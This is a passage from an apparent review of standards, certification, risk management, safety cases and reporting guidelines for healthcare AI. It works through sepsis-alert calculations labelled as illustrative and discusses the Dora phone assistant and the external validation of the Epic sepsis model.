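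Health AI companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include Viz.ai, whose audit covered dataset management and performance monitoring among other areas (The ICE Community); the imaging firm Subtle Medical (24x7); and Mentech, a Dutch maker of AI for long-term care (TÜV NORD, *Milestone for safe AI use within healthcare*). These are individual announcements, and GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 survey does not include ISO/IEC 42001, so these sources give little idea of the total number of certificates.

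BS 30440 is a standard against which products are certified. BSI published the 34-page document on 25 July 2023, after Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust had trialled similar guidance, according to National Health Executive's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare medical devices*. It covers five phases: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. Its auditable clauses cover matters such as clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work and fair outcomes for different groups. It also includes criteria on carbon impact, which is unusual in this literature, and addresses human factors in all five phases.

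Sujan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, advise developers to assess themselves first, list the gaps and collect evidence for the external auditor as they build. They also point out that the standard assumes the supplier knows how the model was designed or can find out, which is a problem for products built on general-purpose language models. A supplier that cannot find out would fail unless it built an "assurance wrapper" around the model, and the standard does not explain how to build one.

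There is much less evidence of uptake for BS 30440 than for ISO/IEC 42001. No announcement of a product certified to BS 30440 is readily visible, though some certificates may be unpublicized. BSI had issued more than 50 certificates for AI medical devices by September 2025, but these concern device regulations and applicable standards in general, so they do not measure demand for BS 30440. Device makers already face legally required audits and may see little reason to pay for a voluntary one unless hospitals insist on it.

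*Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a scoping review, found no harmonised guidance on who should be on an audit team for healthcare AI and no formal requirement for how often audits should happen.

### One requirement across the documents

These documents overlap, for example on the separation of training and test patients. Under Principle 4 of Good Machine Learning Practice, makers should consider every source of dependence between the two sets, including patients, sites and the way the data were acquired. Sites and acquisition methods matter because scans from one machine can share marks that a model learns to recognise, even when no patient appears in both sets.

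The older standards address the split between training and test data only indirectly. ISO 13485 requires planned tests with a justified sample size, so a test plan might describe the split if the maker thought to include it. Under IEC 62304, a maker could describe the split in its development plan and use version control to record which files went into each set. A validation plan under IEC 82304-1 specifies the users, setting, tasks and criteria for success. A maker could satisfy much of that by watching radiologists use the product, without proving that the test scans came from patients who were absent from the training data.

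The split fits more naturally in the data engineering process of ISO/IEC 5338. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would probably check that the company has a procedure for managing datasets and follows it, while a BS 30440 auditor would look at the evidence for one product.

A single dated list showing which patients belong to which set could therefore serve as evidence under all seven. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends such reuse, with one assurance file that cross-references existing evidence. Reuse saves work, but a hospital should not treat several certificates as independent checks, because if the list is wrong, every audit that relied on it is wrong too.

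### Process and performance

Critics usually object that these audits certify how a company works, not how well its product performs. ISO 13485 and IEC 62304 set no minimum sensitivity, so a company can fully document the development of a poor model. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on an existing distinction between audits of a provider's governance and audits of the technology itself, and argue for doing both because each gives incomplete information. They rely on the widely held premise that a better process causes better results, and do not try to demonstrate it. They tried their framework on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool, so its early support comes from outside medicine.

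Recall figures support both sides. IntuitionLabs cites research that traced 50% of US recalls of AI devices to faults in design or software process, compared with 22% of recalls across all devices cleared through 510(k), the most common route to the US market. That suggests engineering discipline matters a great deal for AI, but the faults occurred even though FDA already required device makers to run a quality system. In a separate analysis of 950 AI devices, those with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. This favours the critics, though careful makers may be more likely both to run studies and to build sound products.

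The best reply to the criticism is that records can expose errors that test results don't show. In the example of the five scans, the flawed split would produce an excellent test score, so an auditor who looked only at performance would miss the problem. The list of patients in each set would reveal it in minutes, but only if the auditor knew to ask for the list, which is a good reason to want auditors who understand machine learning.

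Some certifiers now test products too. In November 2024, BSI announced that the Japanese eye-imaging company DeepEyeVision was the first client of its service for testing algorithms and datasets (BSI, 2024). BSI verified that the company's models and training data were "performing as reported". This testing goes further than reading procedures, but confirming the maker's figures does not establish whether they are good enough for a particular hospital.

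### Stages covered

| Document | What it examines | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | The company | 1 to 4 and 7, in general terms | Anything specific to data or models |
| IEC 62304 | Software development and maintenance | 2 and part of 7 | Data, user needs, final validation |
| IEC 82304-1 | The software product | 1, part of 4, and 7 | Training and test data |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | The AI life cycle | 1 to 3, 6 and 7 | Clinical evaluation |
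| Good Machine Learning Practice | The device and its development | 1 to 4 and 7, with user information for 6 | Thresholds and specified records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Any stage the organisation manages | Performance of a particular product |
| BS 30440 | The healthcare AI product | 1 to 4, 6 and 7 | Models whose origins the supplier cannot explain |

None of the seven documents grants market clearance (stage 5), though regulators accept some of them as part of the evidence. They cover stage 6 mostly from the supplier's side. The exception is ISO/IEC 42001, which also applies to organisations that only use AI. A hospital could therefore seek certification for how it chooses and runs the AI products it buys.

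## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Two documents address whether a product is safe enough to use, a question that the maker's engineering records can leave open even when they are complete. A hazard analysis is an assessment of how the product could hurt someone and how often. A safety case is an argument, based on that analysis and other evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

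### ISO 14971 step by step

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and it distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to a hazard. For a deterioration alert that screens for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the hazard is a missed case, the hazardous situation is a septic patient whom nobody is treating, and the harm is organ damage or death.

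The maker works through these steps:

1. **Plan.** Assign responsibilities and set criteria for acceptable risk.
2. **Describe the use.** Record the intended use, foreseeable misuse and any features that affect safety.
3. **Identify hazards.** Trace the events that could lead from each hazard to harm, in normal use as well as after a fault.
4. **Estimate each risk.** Judge how severe and how probable the harm is.
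5. **Evaluate each risk.** Compare it with the criteria in the plan.
6. **Control the risks.** Prefer a safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. Check that each control works and creates no new hazard.
7. **Judge what remains.** Weigh the remaining risk, taken as a whole, against the medical benefit.
8. **Review and keep watching.** Confirm before release that the team followed the plan, then reopen the analysis if experience in use contradicts it.

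The results also inform the choice of software safety class under IEC 62304. ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk from the same alert is acceptable.

### One hazard in numbers

Suppose the alert misses 10% of septic patients, staff also miss 20% of those, and 5% of the patients whom both miss come to harm because treatment starts late. These figures are invented for illustration:

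0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 harm per 1,000 septic patients

One possible control is for a nurse to screen every patient once a shift, whatever the alert shows. If that cuts the share that staff miss from 20% to 10%, the risk falls to 0.5 per 1,000.

Another control is to lower the alert's threshold so that it misses 6% of cases. That cuts this risk to 0.6 per 1,000, but it also produces more false alarms, and staff may start to ignore correct alerts. Suppose staff used to ignore 2% of correct alerts and now ignore 4%, and that 5% of patients whose alerts are ignored come to harm. Harm from ignored alerts then rises from 0.9 to about 1.9 per 1,000. The total for both hazards rises from 1.9 to about 2.5 per 1,000, even though the control reduced the original hazard as intended. Step 6 therefore includes a check for new hazards.

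The inputs are easy to get wrong. The 20% staff miss rate has to come from patients whom the alert missed. Those patients may have unusual symptoms that also mislead staff, so the staff's miss rate across all septic patients would probably underestimate it. Small tests add uncertainty. If a maker tests the alert on 100 septic patients and it misses 10, the 95% confidence interval for the alert's miss rate is about 5% to 18%. With the other two figures fixed, the risk then ranges from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

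### Guidance for machine learning

BS/AAMI 34971, which BSI and the US medical instrumentation association AAMI published in 2023, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. Four of its topics bear directly on the sepsis alert:

- **Data.** Doctors tend to order certain blood tests when they already suspect sepsis. A model trained on those records may partly learn to detect the doctor's suspicion, and so help least with the patients nobody is worried about.
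- **Bias.** An average miss rate of 10% could be 8% for four-fifths of patients and 18% for the rest. The second group's risk would be 1.8 per 1,000.
- **Overtrust.** Nurses may come to treat a silent alert as reassurance. If the share that staff miss doubles to 40%, the risk doubles to 2 per 1,000 with no change in the software.
- **Adaptive systems.** If a model keeps learning after release, the figures in the original analysis may stop being true.

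ISO (2026) published an international counterpart, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June. It builds on the 2023 document and adds no new process or requirements to ISO 14971, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), had annexes with examples of bias, hazards, safety characteristics and considerations about autonomy.

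The new specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. Makers of those devices can still follow ISO 14971, but they have to work out for themselves how to analyse a hazard such as an invented symptom in a patient summary.

### The English pair: DCB0129 and DCB0160

ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers, but two of the three figures in the sepsis calculation depend on the hospital. The NHS in England therefore divides the work between two standards. DCB0129 requires the maker to analyse the risks of its product, and DCB0160 requires each organisation that deploys the product to analyse the risks of using it locally. Each hospital needs its own safety case, although the maker can reuse one for all its customers.

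Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional trained in digital safety, who signs off the work. Each side also keeps a hazard log and summarises its safety argument in a clinical safety case report. One NHS buying framework, described in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, requires suppliers to submit the log, the report and a risk management plan. The log must track each hazard from detection to monitoring.

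A maker that has completed ISO 14971 can reuse much of the analysis for DCB0129, but *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) describes three main differences. The NHS standards cover only risks to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers users. The NHS standards require a clinical safety officer, which ISO 14971 does not. Under ISO 14971, makers have to disclose only the remaining risks and may keep the rest of their files private, whereas they must give the DCB0129 report to the hospital. That report also lists any controls that the maker is passing on to the hospital. For example, if the maker of the sepsis alert relies on nurses screening every shift, the hospital needs to know that before the alert goes live.

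Sources disagree about which products the two standards cover. Shahidipour, of NHS England, writes that they do not apply to standalone medical device software outside a health IT system. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the 2018 versions as updates "to include medical devices". Whichever source is right, the standards probably cover an image reader that a hospital connects to its record system.

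The legal duty to follow the standards is also weaker than the common description "mandatory" suggests. According to NHS England, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which generally means they need a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance, in force since July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards.

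NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them supported keeping the requirements mandatory and identified gaps, including in AI governance. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether medical devices should be in scope, whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements, and whether people who are not registered professionals could become safety officers. It raised AI only in the part on implementation guidance. It expects most changes to the standards themselves to come from a different part, so the new AI material may be advice rather than a requirement.

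### How many NHS systems have the documents

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many digital health technologies each was using and how many had safety case reports. They received 204 responses, and 178 organisations reported a total of 14,747 deployments, with a product used at ten hospitals counted ten times.

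| Safety case reports held | Share of deployments with usable data |
|---|---|
| Both maker's and hospital's | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. The figures cover all kinds of digital health technology, so they do not give a compliance rate for AI.

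The 70% figure measures missing paperwork. Some suppliers may have done the analysis without the hospital keeping a copy, and one organisation told the researchers that it did not request or record DCB0129 documents when it bought systems. Organisations also interpreted the scope differently, with NHS provider trusts reporting from 3 to 1,115 technologies. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, but eight were integrated care boards, which plan local services and typically reported only about three technologies. Two of the four authors sell clinical safety services, although the counts came from the NHS organisations.

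The pattern seems to have persisted. In July 2026, Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust (2026) reported that about 135 systems needed the documents and that 11 of them (8%) had both reports.

A shortage of staff time probably explains part of the gap. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a follow-up analysis, which found that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent safety officers. The average trust in the original study had 107 technologies, so each full-time officer would be responsible for about 80. The officers' required training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

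### From hazard log to argument

A hazard log lists risks and controls, but it does not explain why they add up to a safe product. A safety case does this by breaking one main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for goals, strategies and evidence. A small tree for the sepsis alert might look like this, again with invented figures:

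- **Main claim: the alert is acceptably safe for adults on this hospital's wards.**
  - The alert misses no more than 10% of septic patients.
    - *Evidence:* it missed 75 of 1,000 septic patients in the hospital's past records.
  - Staff find at least 80% of the patients whom the alert misses.
    - *Evidence:* an audit of missed cases during a pilot on two wards.
  - Staff act on correct alerts.
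    - *Evidence:* response times from the same pilot.
  - The hospital will notice if any of these stops being true.
    - *Evidence:* a monthly audit with a named owner and a threshold for switching the alert off.

Past records, however many there are, can support only the claim about the alert's miss rate. The claims about staff need evidence from people using the product.

### AMLAS

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building this kind of argument about a machine-learning model. Developers first assess the safety of the whole system, then work through six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument.

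*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two manufacturers in an appraisal involving NHS Digital. Manufacturer A made a system intended to act as the second of two mammogram readers. Manufacturer B predicted which patients were likely to need unplanned care and then coached them. Each manufacturer took part in three one-hour workshops.

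| AMLAS stage | What the developer does | What the manufacturers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Safety scoping | Defines what the model contributes to the safety of the whole system | Both accepted the idea, but judged safety mostly from performance figures |
| 2 Requirements | Turns the system's safety needs into measurable targets for the model | Both had targets, but neither had explicitly derived them from system hazards |
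| 3 Data | Sets requirements for relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Both kept test data separate, but neither had set safety requirements for data |
| 4 Model learning | Trains the model and logs the reasons for design choices | B warned that engineers might see safety as extra work |
| 5 Verification | Tests the model on data withheld from its developers | Both already did such tests; B said extra data could be hard to get |
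| 6 Deployment | Integrates the model and checks that it still meets its safety requirements | A froze its model before deployment and asked hospitals to complete DCB0160 |

The manufacturers' most important difference was in how they connected accuracy to safety. Manufacturer A said that a more accurate model is safer, but that overall safety also depends on deployment and workflow. Manufacturer B had a target of more than 0.80 for the area under the curve, which summarises how well a model ranks patients by risk. Meeting that target is little evidence of safety unless someone has worked out which patients the model gets wrong and what happens to them. Under AMLAS, the sepsis team would use an acceptable rate of harm to set a maximum miss rate, then check the model against it in each patient group.

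Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare but needs supplementary guidance. They wanted an explicit role for clinicians and a test for unfairness between patient groups. They also found that AMLAS has no stage after deployment and does not explicitly involve the hospital in deployment. Three of the six authors worked for manufacturers and two had posts at York, so the review was fairly sympathetic to AMLAS. Two companies also cannot represent the industry.

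Research on AI agents, newer systems that plan and act over many steps, has a similar gap at the end of the life cycle. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating these agents, and only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time.

### The Dora case

A team extended this kind of argument beyond safety for Dora, the telephone assistant that follows up cataract patients. As a class I device, Dora could go on sale without a certificate from an outside body, a route that UK regulators plan to narrow for software. Its maker, Ufonia, had completed a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part of a system could fail and the consequences.

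In its early study, Dora missed about 6% of the patients who needed a clinician. The sepsis calculation also applies to Dora, with one difference. Ward staff see a septic patient whether or not the alert fires, but patients may have no further appointment after a Dora call. Unless a clinician reviews the outcomes, as happens for some kinds of call, the main safeguard is the patient noticing a problem and asking for help.

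Kaas and colleagues applied an "ethics assurance argument" to Dora in four workshops. The argument's main claim is that nobody affected by the system could reasonably object to its use. This rests on claims that the system brings benefit, avoids unjustified harm, does not unduly restrict people's autonomy, and distributes benefits, harms and restrictions on autonomy fairly. The argument also requires transparency, which means the evidence for these claims must be visible and good enough.

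The evidence was strongest for patients' convenience and for savings. In a study of 170 patients (mean age 76), the median score for willingness to recommend Dora was 9 out of 10. An economic analysis comparing 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones estimated a saving of about £2,550. However, people who do not speak English or who have cognitive impairments may be unable to use Dora, although they might still benefit if it frees clinicians' time.

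The less expected findings concerned frontline clinicians. Dora could spare them routine calls, but it could also leave them with only the difficult cases and deprive trainees of practice. Hospital managers choose the system, so individual clinicians have little chance to refuse it. They have little chance to intervene once Dora has its list of patients, since it can call 80 of them at the same time. Yet a clinician might take the blame for a bad outcome. The team noted that it had considered risks to patients, hospitals and the maker more thoroughly than risks to clinicians.

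The workshops' practical suggestions were to let patients choose a call from a human or give them a number to ring if they were worried, and to have hospitals state who is responsible when something goes wrong. The phone number is an ethical safeguard and also a risk control, because it gives patients whom Dora wrongly clears a way to reach a clinician again.

These results were interim, and the participants were the authors, half of whom worked for Ufonia. They planned to include patient representatives, managers, regulators and more frontline clinicians later, so the claim that nobody could reasonably object still needed testing with most of the people who might.

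### Arguing towards a foregone conclusion

A manufacturer that wants to sell a product knows from the start that its safety case must conclude the product is safe. The writer may then collect supporting evidence and stop looking for problems. In a well-known example from aviation, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years.

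In the NHS, a council of clinical safety officers made a similar assumption in 2024, arguing that older systems that have run for years without problems probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time, and cite a fault in the national breast screening IT system that affected 122,000 women and went undiscovered or uncorrected for nine years. They also describe safety cases that were lightly edited templates, that nobody had updated after the system changed, or that a hospital had copied from elsewhere.

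In the Dora case, the team found no clearly unacceptable combination of risk and lost autonomy. That finding depended on assuming that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", but the team had not settled what "undue" means.

Kaas and colleagues defend the method mainly on the grounds that an explicit argument is open to challenge. For example, readers can criticise the word "undue" because the team wrote down its reasoning. The workshops also identified risks to clinicians that a maker would have had little commercial reason to look for. But openness helps only if someone with different interests reads the argument. DCB0160 gives that job to the hospital using the product, yet Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that about 78% of deployments have no DCB0160 safety case. The current standards also have no mechanism for auditing a safety case's quality.

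A better protection is to write down in advance what would disprove each claim. An audit can test whether "staff find at least 80% of the patients whom the alert misses", whereas a claim as vague as "staff respond appropriately to alerts" is almost impossible to disprove. An outside reviewer can then check whether the hospital did the audit and what it found, without relying on the author's judgement.

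### Stages covered

| Document or method | Who does the work | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Maker | 1 to 4 and 7 | A fixed level of acceptable risk |
| BS/AAMI 34971 and ISO/TS 24971-2 | Maker | As ISO 14971, with most detail on 2 | Generative AI, in the ISO document |
| DCB0129 | Maker | 1 to 4 and 7, with information for 6 | Requirements specific to AI |
| DCB0160 | Deploying organisation | 6 and 7 | Requirements specific to AI |
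| AMLAS | Developer | 1 to 3 and part of 6 | Anything after deployment |
| Ethics assurance argument | Maker, hospital and the people affected | 4, 6 and 7 | An agreed test for "undue" or "unjustified" |

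## Tests on stored patient data

The miss rate in the sepsis alert's safety case came from the hospital's past records. Much of the published evidence on clinical AI comes from the same kind of test, in which a team runs a model on data hospitals have already collected and compares the output with what happened to the patients. TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM list what authors should report about such a test. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether to believe the result, and FUTURE-AI covers both what developers should do and what they should document.

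### Internal, external and local validation

The result of a test depends heavily on whose records the team uses. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes external validation, which uses other data, from two kinds of test that use the development data. Testing a model on exactly the patients it learned from gives its apparent performance, which is usually better than its performance on new patients. Internal validation reuses the development data more carefully, by splitting or resampling them.

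Cross-validation is a common internal method. A team divides its patients into, say, five groups, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test set. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose the team picks the 20 blood tests most strongly related to sepsis across all its patients, and then cross-validates a model that uses those 20. The test patients have already influenced the choice of blood tests, so the score will be too high. PROBAST+AI therefore includes a question on whether the team repeated every development step within each round.

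Internal validation covers only one source of patients. An external test at another hospital brings in different scanners, laboratory routines and diagnostic habits. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) recommends external validation for every tool, and local validation most strongly for tools meant for clinical use. If a model does worse at a new site, it advises adjusting the model to local data and testing it again.

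Good external results at three hospitals are therefore some reason to expect a model to work well at a fourth, but no guarantee. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". They use "evaluation" to avoid the two meanings of "validation".

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The usual measure is the c statistic, also called the area under the curve. For a sepsis model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

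Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. Among patients whom the model puts at 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should develop the outcome. Collins and Moons recommend a plot of predicted against observed risk, because a single number can hide errors at low and high risks when the model is right on average.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a programmer halved every predicted risk, the ranking of patients and the c statistic would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 20% would appear to have a risk of 10%. A hospital that calls a doctor when the predicted risk reaches 15% would not call one for that patient.

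Developers can damage calibration without noticing. Sepsis is rare, so a team may train on an artificially balanced set in which half the patients have it. If the real share on the wards is 5%, and the team changed nothing else about the mix of patients, the predicted odds need correcting:

true odds = predicted odds × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.50)

A predicted risk of 80% (odds of 4) then becomes a risk of 17% (odds of about 0.21). TRIPOD+AI requires authors to explain any such balancing and how they recalibrated afterwards, and PROBAST+AI has assessors check that they did.

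### Which study needs which document

| Document | For | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Authors who build or test a model that estimates a patient's risk | 27 items, 52 with sub-items | A deterioration alert |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Authors who compare an AI test with a reference standard | 40 items | An image reader that detects cancer |
| CLAIM (2020, updated 2024) | Authors of AI studies in medical imaging | 44 items | How a team built and tested that image reader |
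| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Anyone judging a prediction model or a study of one | 34 questions and 6 ratings of applicability | A hospital reading the alert's published results |

Some studies need two of these guidelines. A study of a model that reads a mammogram and estimates the chance of cancer within five years is both an imaging study and a prediction study, so it would use both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* warns researchers not to treat the various resources as interchangeable. Early live studies have their own guideline, DECIDE-AI, and randomised trials have CONSORT-AI. There are separate guidelines for studies of language models.

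**TRIPOD+AI** replaced a 2015 checklist written mainly for regression, the traditional statistical method. An international group led from Oxford and Utrecht started with 65 candidate items and agreed the new checklist through a Delphi process, in which experts rate items anonymously over several rounds and see how others voted. Of the 200 people who responded in the second round, 179 were in Europe or North America. Participants in an online meeting settled the disputed items in July 2022. An item on patient and public involvement drew 69% support, below the 70% threshold, but the organisers kept it for discussion and it is now item 19.

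The items cover where the data came from, how the team defined the outcome, missing data, sample size, fairness, and performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. Authors who build a model must also provide the full model, such as its code or formula, and state any restrictions on access. A company can therefore comply without releasing its model if it discloses the restriction.

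**STARD-AI** adapts a general guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. Its planners argued in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific reporting rules, which made the algorithms hard to compare. A steering committee took the guideline through another Delphi process, and Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Authors must describe who labelled the data and with what experience, how they chose the reference standard, and whether they fixed the cut-off for a positive result in advance. A team that tries many cut-offs on the test data and reports the best one will overstate the test's accuracy.

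**CLAIM** goes into more detail on images. It covers how the team prepared and annotated the scans, divided them into training and test sets, and designed and trained the model. The 2020 edition had 42 items. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is the current edition, published after a formal Delphi process.

**PROBAST+AI** is the only one of the four designed to produce a verdict. It draws on three Delphi rounds, with 95, 144 and 131 respondents, and a consensus meeting in October 2023. Assessors first state the use they have in mind, then answer questions about the participants, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome and the analysis. Sixteen questions cover how the model was built and lead to a quality rating. Eighteen cover how it was tested and lead to a rating for risk of bias, meaning systematic error in the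 performance figures.

One rating can be good when the other is poor. A careful test of a badly built model still gives trustworthy figures, but a careless test gives unreliable ones however well the model was built. Applicability is a further rating. A sound study of a sepsis model in intensive care may be of little use to a hospital that wants an alert for its general wards.

The documents also share authors. Collins and Moons led TRIPOD+AI and co-wrote PROBAST+AI, and Collins also co-wrote STARD-AI and FUTURE-AI. This probably helps keep the definitions consistent, but it means agreement between the documents is not independent support for their advice.

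### The same tool in two clinics

Consider a tool with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and suppose 2,000 patients take the test in each of two clinics.

| | Specialist clinic, 30% have the disease | General clinic, 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 600 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 540 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 210 | 285 |
| Positive predictive value | 540 ÷ 750 = 72% | 90 ÷ 375 = 24% |

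As with Dora, the predictive value falls when fewer patients have the condition. A study using cases from a specialist archive could report the 72% accurately and still mislead a general clinic.

None of the documents explicitly requires calculating the 24%. STARD-AI comes closest. It requires authors to cross-tabulate the tool's results against the reference standard, so anyone can calculate the predictive value in the study. Authors must also address whether the share of patients with the disease matches what is expected among the intended users' patients. An honest report of the archive study would have to disclose the mismatch, and a reader could then calculate the 24%.

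TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report the number of patients with and without the outcome and describe the target population. It lets them choose their own performance measures, so they could leave out predictive values. CLAIM calls for the clinical characteristics of the patients in each part of the data, which may reveal the 30%. PROBAST+AI places no requirements on authors, but someone using it to assess the study for a general clinic should mark it down for applicability. Guidance more widely is no stricter. López Medina and colleagues found that only 15.9% of frameworks included clinical indicators such as predictive values or calibration, while 31.8% included technical ones such as sensitivity.

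The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both clinics, but they may differ. If the specialist clinic's patients mostly have advanced disease, the tool will detect it easily there and may miss more of the early cases in the general clinic. STARD-AI covers this too, through items on how severe the disease was and what other conditions the patients without it had.

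### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation of a hospital alert tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which the company Epic supplied with its electronic record system. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

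The c statistic was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert set to fire at a score of 6, the published counts work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33%, specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%. The alert would have fired in 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the septic patients. It did identify 183 septic patients (7% of all septic patients) who had not received antibiotics promptly, but staff would have had to review nearly 7,000 flagged stays to find them.

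Michigan is a single health system, and the model may have performed better elsewhere. Different definitions of sepsis could also explain part of the gap. The confidence interval is narrow, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hospitals had adopted the model widely before an independent test of this size appeared, and the maker's figures did not predict its performance at Michigan well.

These results apply to an earlier version of the model. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. PROBAST+AI is meant to catch problems with predictors such as these orders, since one of its questions is whether each predictor would be available when the model is supposed to be used. Like the blood tests in the earlier sepsis example, antibiotic orders often reflect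 a suspicion the doctor already has.

STAT also reported that Epic was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own data before using it. That should improve the fit, but it makes local validation more important, because each hospital would have a slightly different model and could rely less on tests published by other hospitals.

### FUTURE-AI

TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM would have made Epic's original evidence easier to examine, but none of them would have required anyone to run a test in Michigan. *FUTURE-AI* (2025) goes further and sets out 30 practices for designing, testing, deploying and monitoring healthcare AI. Its consortium of 117 members from 50 countries grouped most of the practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The rest cover general matters such as privacy and regulation.

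The first drafts came from five European projects on medical imaging, and the consortium later widened the scope to all of healthcare. After seven rounds of feedback and discussion, each recommendation passed the final vote with less than 5% disagreement.

The 2023 preprint rates each of 30 practices as "recommended" or "highly recommended", separately for research tools and for tools intended for clinical use. Thirteen are highly recommended for research tools and 26 for clinical ones. Testing on external data is highly recommended for both. Local validation, a logging system, periodic audits and a study of clinical benefit and safety are highly recommended only for clinical tools. This division seems sensible, because a team with an early prototype has no users whose activity it could log and no specific hospital to validate the tool for.

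The consortium reached near-unanimity partly by discarding, in an early round, recommendations that drew significant negative feedback, particularly those that named specific methods. It also rejected a proposal that third parties carry out clinical evaluations, because it considered this impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. FUTURE-AI therefore lists what developers should do but gives few details on how well they should do it. A developer must evaluate bias, for instance, but can choose the measure and decide how much bias is tolerable. Unlike BS 30440, FUTURE-AI was not written as a set of criteria for an external auditor to certify products against.

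### How fully papers follow the checklists

Most of the recent counts of reported items use CLAIM. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 papers on brain tumours published from 2018 to 2021. The papers reported an average of 20 of CLAIM's 42 items, with a range of 10 to 31. Those published before March 2020 could not have followed CLAIM, so the average partly reflects what authors reported without its guidance.

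*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies. They earned 98% of the available points for the title and abstract and 70% for the introduction, but only 19.8 of 38 points (52%) for methods. The low methods score matters because that section is where a reader would find out whether the test patients were separate from the training patients. Scores rose over the years.

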